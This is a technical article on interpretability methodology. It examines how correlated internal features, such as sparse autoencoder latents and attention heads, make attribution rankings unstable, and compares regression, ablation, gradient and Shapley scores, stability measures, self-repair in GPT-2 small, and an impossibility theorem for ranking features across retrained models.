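# Stability of feature attributions when a model's internal features are highly correlated

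## What is being attributed, and what counts as a stable answer

Feature attribution methods explain what a neural network does by scoring its internal parts. A researcher picks a behaviour, such as a language model's habit of continuing "the keys to the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is", and works out how much each part of the network contributes to it. The researcher then reports the parts that contribute most, usually a short list of neurons, attention heads or other components.

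The list of features that an attribution analysis credits can change when someone repeats the work, and correlation is one reason. If two features rise and fall together on every input, the inputs provide little basis for crediting one over the other, so a second analysis may name the other one. The list can also change because the sample of inputs was small, the prompts mixed several tasks, or the scores were rough approximations, and it is hard to tell which cause is responsible just by comparing the lists.

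### The objects

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a vector of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. These numbers are the model's activations. A neuron is a single unit within a layer and has one activation per token. An attention head is a larger component. For each token, it computes weights over that token and the earlier ones, and uses them to move information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream.

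Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them poor units of explanation. Researchers therefore often train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to represent the activations as a longer vector whose entries are mostly zero. In the standard form, given by Chanin (2026) in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, an encoder maps the activation vector x to z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), and a decoder reconstructs x as x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec. Training reduces the reconstruction error while keeping the number of non-zero entries in z low.

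Each entry of z belongs to one latent. A latent has an activation, which measures how strongly it fires on a given token, and a decoder direction, which is the vector it adds to the rebuilt activations when it fires. Latents fire rarely: in an SAE with 65,536 latents, of which 160 fire on an average token, a latent fires on average on about one token in 400.

A feature here is any internal variable that a researcher might credit with a behaviour, such as a neuron, an attention head or a latent. A circuit is a subgraph of these features and their connections that is supposed to produce the behaviour.

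### Scoring, then selecting

Almost every study goes through two steps, and Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, write them down for circuits. Take a clean input x and a corrupted version x′, say the same sentence with a different year in it. Run the model on both and store the value of component e each time. Then run the model on x again, but swap in the value that e had on x′. The score is the change in the output:

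S(e, x, x′) = Y(x, M_e(x′)) − Y(x, M_e(x))

Here M_e is the component's value and Y measures the output, such as how much more strongly the model predicts the right word than a wrong one. Averaging over many pairs of inputs gives each component one score. Selection then turns the scores into a list of components by keeping the top k, those above a threshold, or those that form a connected graph.

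Selecting components can make a small change in their scores look large. Suppose the threshold is 0.50 and two components score 0.51 and 0.49. If the first score falls by 0.02 and the second rises by 0.02, the second component replaces the first on the list. If a study reports only the overlap between lists, readers can't tell whether the scores changed slightly or a great deal.

### Firing together and pointing the same way

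"Similar" has two meanings for latents, and they come apart easily. Take a toy model whose activations have just two dimensions, and three latents with these directions and activations:

| | Latent A | Latent B | Latent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Input 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Input 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Input 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Input 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

A and B have orthogonal directions (cosine 0), but they always fire together and equally strongly, so their activation correlation is 1. A and C have similar directions (cosine 0.8), but they never fire on the same input, and their activation correlation is −0.87.

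Correlation between activations makes credit ambiguous. Suppose latents A and B always rise by equal amounts across a set of inputs, and the output rises by 4 whenever both rise by 1. Then "all A", "all B" and "half each" fit those inputs equally well. Setting A to zero while leaving B alone would distinguish the three accounts, but it puts the model in a state that none of these inputs produces. A retrained autoencoder might also replace both latents with a single one along the sum of their directions, reconstructing the same activations with one active latent instead of two.

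Similarity of direction matters for a separate question, whether a latent in one autoencoder is "the same" as a latent in another. For this reason, Chanin keeps two scores in experiments on synthetic data, where the true features are known. One score matches latents to true features by the cosine of their directions, and the other measures whether a latent fires when its true feature does.

### What a run may vary

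To test stability, someone repeats the analysis with something changed. Four things are candidates, and each puts a different claim at risk.

| What varies between runs | What stays fixed | Claim under test |
|---|---|---|
| The input sample | Settings, autoencoder, model | Other prompts from the same source would give the same answer |
| The method's settings | Inputs, autoencoder, model | The answer does not hang on choices another researcher might make differently |
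| The autoencoder's seed | The model and its activations | The latents belong to the model and not just to one trained dictionary |
| The model's seed | Architecture, data, training recipe | The answer holds for models of this kind and not just for this one |

The older literature on choosing input variables for statistical models dealt with fewer sources of variation. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, define stability as robustness to the sampling of the data and to the algorithm's randomness. In interpretability, that randomness can come both from training the model and from training the autoencoder.

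The usual way to vary the input sample is to bootstrap it, which means drawing a new dataset of the same size from the old one, with replacement, and rerunning the whole analysis. Méloux and colleagues did this 100 times per dataset and often got noticeably different circuits. They also varied settings, for example by replacing the mean over inputs with the median. Changing some settings also changes what is being measured. Corrupting the input with strong noise instead of weak noise identifies the components that respond to a large disturbance instead of a small one, so two different answers may both be right.

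Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on the same small model, with the same data in the same order. Only 42% of the latents had a close counterpart in the other autoencoder. The share of latents that match depends on the autoencoder's settings. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports matches for 91.8% of latents at a width of 512 and 54.5% at 32,768, though the wider autoencoders also had more latents active at once. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, apply the same idea to individual latents by giving each one a reappearance probability.

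It helps to check that the seed actually changed. The team behind Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders, told Paulo and Belrose that all the autoencoders in it started from the same random seed. In concurrent work, another team matched latents across neighbouring layers in that collection with good results, and the shared seed probably helped.

Retraining the model is the test that takes the most compute. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained up to 50 copies of each of 26 small architectures and looked for each head's best match in the other copies. Heads in the middle layers matched worst, while the residual stream was comparatively stable. Whether a mismatch counts as a failure depends on what was claimed. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) tracked heads that attend to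 the previous token. Across seeds, these heads formed at similar points in training, between about 512 and 2,000 steps, but not in the same place in the model. A claim that models like this develop such a head therefore holds under a new seed, though a claim that the head sits in layer 3 may not.

Not every explanation needs to pass this test. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) distinguishes explaining what one model learned from explaining what a class of models learns. Someone auditing a single deployed model wants the first kind of explanation, which isn't undermined if a sister model works differently.

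### Measures and their chance levels

Nogueira and colleagues noted in 2018 that no single measure of stability was generally accepted. The choice of measure depends first on what a run returns, because most measures apply only to subsets of features and others only to full rankings (Alaiz-Rodríguez and Parnell, 2020).

The common similarity measure for subsets is the Jaccard index, the size of the intersection divided by the size of the union. Two lists of 50 features that share 25 have a Jaccard index of 25/75, or 0.33, even though half of each list is the same.

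Spearman's rank correlation compares full rankings. It equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a feature's two ranks and n is the number of features. It is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown prove in *On the Use of Spearman's Rho to Measure the Stability of Feature Rankings* that it is the natural measure when the final ranking comes from averaging ranks. However, it is a poor measure of stability at the top of a long list. If the top fifty of 16,384 ranked latents swap places with the next fifty, Spearman's correlation stays above 0.999999, while the Jaccard index of the two top-fifty lists drops to zero.

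The flip rate is the probability that two runs rank a given pair of features in opposite orders. If each run independently puts A above B with probability p, the flip rate is 2p(1 − p), which peaks at one half when both orders are equally likely. The rate also depends on how ties are treated. Caraker and colleagues work out a case with m interchangeable features, where each retraining ranks one at random above the rest, which stay tied. If ties do not count as flips, the flip rate of a given pair is 2/m², or 0.08 for m = 5. Breaking the ties at random raises it to one half.

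Latents from two autoencoders come in no particular order, so they have to be matched before they can be compared. Paulo and Belrose use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest average cosine. They count a latent as shared if matching on encoder directions and matching on decoder directions give it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. This threshold is demanding, since among 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest to a given one would typically have a cosine of about 0.15.

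Other cosine similarities have a much higher baseline. Bali and colleagues compare heads by their attention weights. Even unrelated heads get a positive score, because these weights are never negative and the first token can attend only to itself. In one eight-layer architecture, the average best match falls from about 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5. The drop shows that heads match less closely in layer 5, but the score can't be read as the percentage preserved.

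Overlap between lists also has a chance level. If two runs each pick 50 features at random from N, each feature on the first list has a 50/N chance of being on the second, so the lists share 50²/N features on average. With 16,384 latents, that average is 0.15, and most pairs of lists share nothing. If a filter has already cut the candidates to 60, two random lists of 50 share about 42 features on average, and at least 40 because each list leaves out only ten. Random selection alone then gives a Jaccard index of about 0.71, which would look like good agreement in a results table.

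There are two common corrections. One divides the observed Jaccard index by its approximate chance value, k/(2N − k) for lists of length k; the ratio is the lift. The other is the index that Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, built on the number of shared features r:

(rN − k²) / (k(N − k))

The Kuncheva index is 0 on average for random lists and 1 for identical ones. Two lists of 50 that share ten latents from a pool of 16,384 have a Jaccard index of only 0.11, but a lift of about 73 and a Kuncheva index of 0.20. Two lists of 50 that share 42 latents from a pool of 60 have a Jaccard index of 0.72, a lift of 1.01 and a Kuncheva index of 0.04. Lifts from pools of different sizes are hard to compare because the maximum is 654 in the large pool and only 1.4 in the small one.

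Neither correction accounts for correlation. If one run lists latent A and the next lists the correlated latent B instead, the stability score falls as much as it would if the two were unrelated. *On the Stability of Feature Selection in the Presence of Feature Correlations* (Sechidis, Papangelou and colleagues, 2019) addresses this problem.

### A steady average over unsteady latents

Automated interpretability is an example of how much a summary figure can leave out. One language model describes a latent based on text that activates it, and a second model scores the description. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested whether such scores are repeatable. In one experiment, they generated five descriptions for each of 159 latents from Apertus-8B, a Swiss language model. Each description was based on a new draw of ten examples from the hundred that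 activated the latent most strongly. The "detection" score measures how well the scoring model can use the description to distinguish text that activates the latent from text that does not, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing.

The average score was stable across the five draws (0.604, 0.599, 0.600, 0.603 and 0.601), but the ranking of latents was not. The intraclass correlation, the share of the variance that comes from lasting differences between latents, was 0.071. The ten best latents in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another at 0.99 times the chance rate.

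These results are compatible because averaging reduces noise. The scores within a draw had a standard deviation of about 0.05, so even if each score were random, the mean of 159 of them would move by only about 0.004 between draws. Each score is based on ten activating and ten non-activating texts, so one changed verdict moves it by 0.05, as much as the typical spread between latents. Which latents make the top ten is therefore largely a matter of luck. The mean of another score, "simulation", was not steady and ranged from −0.128 to 0.459 over the same five draws.

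The same score can look very stable in a different test. Van der Ben and colleagues took a separate sample of 256 latents from Apertus-8B, kept the examples fixed and changed only the wording of the descriptions. The intraclass correlation for detection was 0.926 and the top-ten lift was about 44, so researchers who had tested only rewording would have concluded that the ranking was stable.

The results of this experiment can be explained without correlated latents, and scoring more text per latent should reduce the noise. More text would not help with A and B in the toy example if they always fire equally. Méloux and colleagues distinguish between these two situations. Non-identifiability means that even unlimited data would not single out one answer. Instability is what one observes, and it may come from non-identifiability, a small sample or a crude approximation.

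### Stable and wrong

A method can also give the same wrong answer in every run. A rule that breaks every tie in favour of the latent with the lower index will rank A above B in every run on a given autoencoder. The flip rate is zero, but the ranking doesn't show which of the two matters.

Chanin found something similar in a published benchmark. Targeted Probe Perturbation scores an autoencoder by switching off the latents most important for recognising one category and checking that recognition of other categories suffers less. With 500 latents switched off, the score was repeatable, with a mean of 0.345 and a standard deviation of 0.010 (about 3% of the mean) over five runs on the same autoencoder. But when Chanin scored autoencoders at successive points in training, the score fell, which would make an untrained autoencoder better than a trained one.

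## Scoring features: how each method divides credit between correlated ones

When two latents in a trained model have correlated activations, a researcher can measure how much each contributes to an output with four common kinds of score: a regression coefficient, the effect of an ablation, a gradient or a Shapley value. These scores can disagree about the same pair of latents, and correlation is only sometimes the reason. Correlation directly makes regression coefficients less reliable. Ablation and gradients can work with correlated features, but they give misleading scores when either feature can substitute for the other. For Shapley values, the effect of correlation depends on which of two definitions the researcher uses.

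### Regression on activations

A regression needs no intervention on the model. The researcher records the activations of A and B on n inputs, along with the output, and fits the output as a weighted sum of the two. Suppose both activations have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is r, and the noise left over has standard deviation s. Least squares gives weights whose covariance matrix is s²(XᵀX)⁻¹, where X is the table of activations. Here XᵀX has n on its diagonal and nr off it, and inverting it gives:

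variance of each weight = s²/(n(1 − r²))

covariance of the two weights = −rs²/(n(1 − r²))

The covariance is negative when r is positive, so a sample that overestimates A's weight tends to underestimate B's. The errors therefore add up in the difference between the weights and largely cancel in their sum:

variance of the difference = 2s²/(n(1 − r))

variance of the sum = 2s²/(n(1 + r))

Suppose the true weights are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, with r = 0.95, n = 100 and s = 1. The standard error is 0.63 for the difference between the estimated weights and 0.10 for their sum. The total of 1.0 is therefore well estimated, but the true difference is only 0.2, so about 38% of samples rank B above A. Two independent samples disagree on the ranking about 47% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random ranking.

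Some of this is ordinary sampling error. Even with uncorrelated latents, 100 inputs would give the wrong order about 8% of the time. Reducing that rate to 5% takes about 135 inputs when r = 0 and about 2,700 when r = 0.95. At r = 1 the matrix has no inverse, so the separate weights can't be identified, but their sum can.

*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) mentions ridge regression as one way to handle correlated inputs. Ridge penalises large weights, which makes the weights vary less between samples. In this example, a ridge penalty of 5 halves the standard error of the difference to 0.32, but it also halves the expected difference to 0.1. Because ridge multiplies the estimated difference by a positive constant, it doesn't change which latent scores higher in any sample, so the ranking is no more reliable.

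A good fit also doesn't show that the model uses either latent. Both may just be correlated with a third feature that drives the output, and if the regression omits that feature, it will assign the feature's weight to A and B.

### Removing one feature, or both

Ablation changes the model's activations and measures the effect, so it can separate features that a regression can't. Suppose a later part of the model computes either a + b or max(a, b), where a and b are the activations of features A and B, and both equal 1.

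With the sum, the output is 2. Setting either latent to zero lowers it by 1, and setting both to zero lowers it by 2. With the maximum, the output is 1. Setting either latent to zero changes nothing, because the other is still 1, but setting both to zero lowers the output to 0.

This calculation does not depend on how often A and B fire together. If the model computes a + b, ablation scores each latent correctly even at a correlation of 1. The problem with the maximum comes from redundancy, since either latent alone is enough to produce the output.

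Correlation affects how often redundancy matters. Suppose latents A and B are each 1 on half of the inputs and 0 on the others. If the output is the maximum of A and B, removing A lowers it on average by 0.5 if the two never fire together, 0.25 if they fire independently, and 0 if they always fire together. If the output is their sum, removing A lowers it by 0.5 on average in all three cases.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe circuits in terms of logic gates. The sum is an ADDER gate, the maximum is an OR gate, and a function that needs both inputs, such as min(a, b), is an AND gate. The direction of the experiment determines which gates a researcher can detect. "Noising" starts from a normal run and corrupts one component at a time. It misses OR gates because the other input maintains the output. "Denoising" starts from a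 corrupted run and restores one component at a time. Restoring either input to an OR gate restores the output, so denoising finds both inputs, but it misses AND gates because restoring one input does not restore the output.

### Backup heads and self-repair

Language models contain redundancy of this kind. The best-known example is in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 144 attention heads, which completes "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In 2023, Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads. Three of them, the name movers, copy the correct name to the output. Another eight, the backup name movers, seemed to take over when the researchers removed those three.

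Researchers call this self-repair. Studies up to 2024 established that it was common and had several sources. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed whole attention layers and found that other layers compensated. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, identified two contributors. Normalisation rescales the residual stream, amplifying what remains after a removal, and some neurons that normally cancel part of the removed signal no longer do so. In their example, an early component adds x to a token's score and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the early component also ends the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3x.

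*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in GPT-2 small. Removing the three name movers reduced the model's margin in favour of the correct name only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times the total damage of removing them separately.

They also proposed finding backups by scoring each head on how much its ablation effect grows once the name movers are removed. A randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time on this score, compared with at most 67% for scores computed on the intact model. Gong and colleagues prove that the intact model may not contain the information needed to identify backups, because a fully dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as a head that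 does nothing.

The method requires the researcher to know which heads to remove first. Removing three other heads with a similar effect on the output didn't expose the backups. Across twelve tests that included other mechanisms, the growth score also had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with a separate measure of repair.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that backups don't switch on when the main components are deleted. They studied four models judging statements true or false, where one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. They moved these neurons in steps from their value on one statement towards their value on its opposite, instead of deleting them. A backup that switches on at some threshold would produce a bend in the response. They found approximately straight lines for 68 of the 81 downstream units they tested,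 and 52 of those 68 sloped against the main neurons. On their account, these units are counterweights that already oppose the signal in the normal model, and deletion releases them rather than switching them on. In GPT-2 small's name circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test behaved this way too.

Other results suggest that the eight backups behave differently from one another. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) found that three of them had about the same effect with or without the name movers. Removing the name movers raised the effect of a fourth from 0.05 to 0.31. A fifth went from hurting performance (−0.36) to helping it (0.24), as it might if it had been counteracting the name movers. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) also reports both patterns in Pythia-410M. As the experimenters removed ten heads one by one, the backup response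 grew, and heads that normally suppress the predicted token suppressed it less.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also show that a head's rank can depend heavily on whether the experiment corrupts or restores it. Corrupting one name mover in a normal run lowered the margin by 0.29, which ranked it twelfth among the 144 heads. Restoring the same head in a corrupted run raised the margin by 2.58 and ranked it first. But restoration left eight of the nine heads that help detect the repeated name out of the top 26, because these heads depend on other heads to use their output. Corruption placed all nine in the top 26.

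### Replacement values that never occur together

When features A and B are correlated but not redundant, the correlation can spoil an ablation only if changing A but not B creates a combination that no real input produces.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that such combinations are almost unavoidable. If a model's natural activations fill a circle of radius R, combining the horizontal coordinate of the rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of the topmost point gives a point 1.41R from the centre, outside the circle. The same happens with every shape except a box aligned with the axes, where the value of one coordinate does not limit the other.

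Correlation makes the mismatch larger. With r = 0.95, the gap between two standardised activations has a standard deviation of 0.32. Replacing A's value with one from a randomly chosen input raises that to 1.41, about 4.5 times as large.

Whether this matters depends on what the model does with the unusual combination. Grant and colleagues call a departure harmless if later computations ignore it, and pernicious if it activates pathways that natural inputs don't. For example, in the function a + 10·max(0, a − b − 0.5), the second term is always zero on natural inputs, where a = b, so B does not affect the output. But setting B to zero when both are 1 raises the output from 1 to 6, which makes B look like the more important latent.

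Researchers often can't control even the size of the change. On the scale that Ahmad and colleagues use, +1 is a neuron's normal value, −1 is its value on the opposite statement and 0 is the midpoint. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on a true statement and 3 on the false version. Setting it to zero on the true statement gives −4, well beyond the opposite value. Setting it to zero on the false statement gives +4, so the ablation makes the neuron's signal four times as strong instead of removing it.

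### Gradients

Ablating every component separately is slow. A gradient method instead uses one forward pass and one backward pass to compute the gradient of the output with respect to every activation, then multiplies each gradient by the change that ablation would make to that activation. Edge attribution patching, a common method for finding circuits, scores connections this way.

When the output is a + b, the slope gives an exact estimate of the effect of removing either latent. When the output is max(a, b), the slope depends on which activation is larger. If a = 1.01 and b = 1, the slope is 1 for A and 0 for B, so the method estimates that removing A would lower the output by 1.01, when the true drop is 0.01. If a falls to 0.99, all the credit moves to B. When two latents fire almost equally strongly, the credit can switch between them from one input to the next, even though removing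 either one alone would barely change the output.

Integrated gradients, which average the slope along a straight line from a baseline to the actual activations, don't solve this. With a baseline of zero, a stays larger than b along the whole line, so A still gets all the credit. Averaging over many inputs works better. If each latent is slightly larger on half of the inputs, each gets about half the credit.

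Other redundant functions, such as min(1, a + b), are flat in the relevant region. At a = b = 1, small changes to either activation leave the output at 1, so both latents score zero, even though removing both takes the output to 0. Chen, Yang and colleagues conclude that gradient estimates made from a normal run miss every connection in an OR gate.

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, found a form of this redundancy inside attention heads. A head scores each token and converts the scores into weights that sum to 1. Suppose two tokens have weights of 0.5 each and carry the same information. If the researcher removes one token's score, its weight moves to the other and the output stays the same. The gradient reflects this:

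slope for token j's score = sⱼ Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

Here sₖ is the weight on token k and gₖ is the slope of the output with respect to that weight. When the tokens that share the weight have equal g, every difference is zero and so is the slope. Edin and colleagues found such cases in every input they examined, averaging 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset.

Their correction flattens the attention weights during the backward pass, which approximates the effect of removing several scores at once. Combined with two other changes, it averaged 2.13 on one measure from a circuit-finding benchmark, compared with 1.56 for the best established method that they could average over all the tasks. It did about as well as that method on a second measure, which ignores the sign of the scores. The correction assumes that a disturbance always affects all the redundant scores together, which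 Edin and colleagues acknowledge won't always be true.

Gradients and ablations disagree more on some tasks than on others. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained small transformers and ranked their 20 components by ablation and by the size of the gradient on each component's weights. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.72 for models that reverse a sequence and 0.27 for models that sort one. In the sorting models, removing the components that the gradient overrated lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average when they were removed one at a time and by 43.8 when they were removed together.

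Ye's 14-fold excess compares the effect of a whole group with that of one average member. The sorting models had about 3.5 overrated attention heads each, so their single effects would add up to a loss of about 11 points. If those heads made up the group, the excess is closer to fourfold, which is still clear evidence of redundancy.

Gradients can find backup heads if the researcher also measures them after removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues computed a gradient score for each head before and after the removal and ranked the heads by the change. Backups outranked other heads 94% of the time, about as often as with their ablation method.

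### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. Let v(S) be the output when only the features in the set S are present. The Shapley value of feature j is a weighted average of what j adds to every possible set of the other features:

φⱼ = Σ over S of [|S|!(M − |S| − 1)!/M!] · [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

M is the number of features. With two features, this is the average of what A adds when it arrives first and what it adds when it arrives second:

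φ_A = ½[v({A}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({A, B}) − v({B})]

The Shapley value is the only rule for dividing credit that meets four conditions: the values add up to the total, a feature that never adds anything gets zero, two features that always add the same amount get the same value, and when two functions are added together, each feature's value is the sum of its values for the separate functions. For max(a, b) at a = b = 1, with zero standing for "absent", each feature gets ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.5, the average of what it adds when it comes first and when it comes second. Ablating one feature at a time gives each a score of zero, because the other keeps the maximum at 1.

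A model needs a value for every feature, so the attribution method has to supply values for absent ones. The marginal version averages the output over values of the absent feature drawn from the whole dataset. The conditional version draws them only from cases that match on the features that are present.

Suppose the model is f = x₁, which ignores x₂. Both features have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is r = 0.9, and both equal 1 on the input in question. We also assume that the expected value of each feature is a linear function of the other, as it is for normally distributed features.

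| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature present | 0 | 0 |
| Only x₁ present | 1 | 1 |
| Only x₂ present | 0 | 0.9 |
| Both present | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of x₁** | **1** | **0.55** |
| **Shapley value of x₂** | **0** | **0.45** |

The whole disagreement comes from the third row. Given x₂ = 1, the expected value of x₁ is 0.9, and the conditional version credits x₂ for that information. There is no sampling error here, so a larger dataset would not bring the two versions closer.

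The choice between marginal and conditional values also affects stability. In the regression example, with true weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and r = 0.95, the marginal values at x₁ = x₂ = 1 are 0.6 and 0.4, while the conditional values are 0.505 and 0.495. If a researcher estimates the weights from 100 inputs, each marginal value has a standard error of 0.32 and each conditional value one of about 0.05. Despite this sixfold reduction, the conditional values still rank the two features in the wrong order in 38% of samples, so a study that reports only ranks would not show the improvement.

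A 2020 paper by Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee described the marginal version as "true to the model" and the conditional version as "true to the data". In *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, Rozenfeld (2024) argues that only the marginal version is sound, because averaging over the whole dataset answers a definite causal question, namely how the model responds when a feature is set by hand. The conditional version amounts to averaging over two incompatible causal assumptions, that x₁ causes x₂ and that x₂ causes x₁, when the data may support neither.

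Defenders of the conditional version reply that the marginal version relies partly on implausible combinations of feature values. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025), in *shapr*, point out that the model never saw these combinations in training and that its output for them has little practical meaning. Defenders also see the credit that x₂ receives as informative. Chen, Covert and colleagues note that an auditor may want to know whether a model relies on a protected characteristic through correlated features, which a marginal value of zero would conceal.

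Rozenfeld accepts that extrapolation is a problem and gives an example in *On Model Extrapolation in Marginal Shapley Values* (2024). Suppose x₂ is 1 when x₁ is positive and 0 otherwise, and two models give identical outputs on every input that can occur. One model extends its straight lines to inputs that cannot occur, and the other stays flat there. With coefficients of 1 and x₁ = −1, Rozenfeld's formulas give x₂ a marginal Shapley value of 0.05 in the first model and −0.65 in the second. He proposes computing the values separately within groups where all combinations of feature values are possible, such as drivers of the same age in insurance data. Dividing the remaining credit between the features requires knowing which one causes the other.

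The conditional version requires the researcher to estimate how every set of features depends on every other. Chen, Covert and colleagues warn that these estimates are generally biased and that the size of the bias is hard to determine except on synthetic data. Jullum and colleagues found that almost all other software packages compute only marginal values, so a reported "SHAP value" is usually marginal, whether or not it is labeled that way.

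The marginal version is easier to justify for a model's internal features than for facts about people, because a researcher can set a latent's activation by hand, and latents from a single autoencoder at the same layer and token don't cause one another. But changing an attention head in an early layer also changes the heads in later layers that depend on it.

### Matching the score to the question

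Much of the apparent disagreement between methods arises because they measure different things. The table gives the scores for A in the two simple functions, with a = b = 1.

| Question | Score | a + b | max(a, b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is lost if A alone goes? | Single ablation | 1 | 0 |
| What does A add if everything else is absent? | Restoring A alone | 1 | 1 |
| How much does a small change in A matter? | Gradient | 1 | 0 or 1, depending on the direction of the change |
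| What is A's share of the total? | Shapley value, with zero for "absent" | 1 | 0.5 |
| What do A and B do together? | Joint ablation | 2 | 1 |

Regression coefficients and conditional Shapley values describe the dataset as well as the model. A coefficient is the weight a feature gets in the best prediction of the output, given the other features in the regression. A conditional Shapley value measures how much knowing a feature's value changes the expected output.

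Whichever score a researcher uses, joint ablation is a useful check on correlated features. The researcher groups features whose activations are strongly correlated, ablates each one alone, ablates the whole group, and compares the joint effect with the sum of the single effects. For two components, Vaidyanathan and colleagues write the relationship as:

joint effect = effect of A + effect of B + interaction

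An interaction near zero is consistent with an additive function such as a + b, so the single-feature scores can be used as they are. A positive interaction suggests redundancy, as with max(a, b), where the interaction is 1. A negative interaction suggests that the features depend on each other, as with min(a, b), where removing either feature lowers the output by 1, and so does removing both.

The signs of the single effects also matter, because a feature whose removal improves the output is more likely to be counteracting another feature than backing it up. In Rushing and Nanda's example, removing the early component lowers the score by 0.3x, removing the later one raises it by 0.7x, and removing both lowers it by 0.3x. The interaction is 0.7x, although neither component can replace the other.

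Correlation is a reasonable way to choose the groups, but it isn't sufficient. In GPT-2 small, a score based on which heads are active together identified the backups almost as well as Gong and colleagues' method, ranking a backup above another head 93% of the time. But removing the eight heads with the highest scores reproduced the effect of removing the real backups much less closely.

Taking all the replacement values for a group from the same input also helps, because A and B then have a combination of values that the model does produce, although these values may still be inconsistent with features outside the group. Removing random groups of the same size shows how much of the damage comes from disturbing more of the model.

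The effect of ablating a group still depends on which other components remain. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating all 144 heads in GPT-2 small lowered the margin by 3.68, less than the 4.75 from ablating only the 26 heads in the circuit. The other 118 heads helped when the circuit was present but pushed the model towards the wrong name once the circuit was ablated. A large positive interaction is therefore evidence of what the group does in that setting, but it gives no reason to rank one member above another.

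## Ranking features across retrained models: an impossibility result

The scores in the last section describe a single trained model. Retraining can produce a model that predicts equally well but relies on different features. Caraker and colleagues prove that no single ranking of the features can be right for all such models. Their lending example has 25 models, 10,000 simulated loan applications and five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus. For 43% of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the top reason for rejection depended on which model was used.

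### The theorem and its proof

Write φⱼ(f) for the score of feature j in model f, which can come from any attribution method, and j ≻ k for "j ranks above k". Caraker and colleagues define three properties of a ranking:

- It is faithful to a model f if j ≻ k whenever φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f).
- It is stable if it is the same for every model.
- It is complete if, for every pair of features, either j ≻ k or k ≻ j.

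An earlier paper, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), uses "complete" differently, to mean that the scores add up to the total being explained. It proves that methods that are both complete in this sense and linear, such as SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. Caraker and colleagues incorrectly describe this as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP has both.

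The theorem's one premise is the Rashomon property, named after Kurosawa's film about conflicting witnesses. *Can we Agree?* (2023) traces the term in statistics to Leo Breiman, who used it in 2001 for near-optimal models that base their predictions on different features. A Rashomon set contains all the models in a class whose loss is below some threshold. For Caraker and colleagues, a pair of features has the Rashomon property if there are models f and f′ such that

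φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f) and φₖ(f′) > φⱼ(f′).

The formal definition doesn't require f and f′ to be equally good, but if one were clearly worse, a researcher could discard it.

To prove this, suppose a ranking is faithful, stable and complete. Completeness means it ranks one of the two features above the other, say j ≻ k. Stability means it gives the same order for f′. But f′ gives k the higher score, so faithfulness requires k ≻ j, which is a contradiction. If the ranking has k ≻ j instead, the contradiction comes from f, which gives j the higher score.

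Taken literally, these definitions make completeness unnecessary. Faithfulness to f requires j ≻ k and faithfulness to f′ requires k ≻ j, so no stable ranking can be faithful to both. Completeness matters only under a weaker reading of "faithful", where a ranking may leave a pair unranked but must never reverse a model's order. The paper's remedy, reporting a tie, depends on this weaker reading.

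*Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) gives an example of such an incomplete ranking. For one expensive house, the top quality rating had the largest attribution in every model that predicted prices well enough. Floor area and garage size also mattered in all of these models, but their order varied, so the published explanation doesn't rank one above the other.

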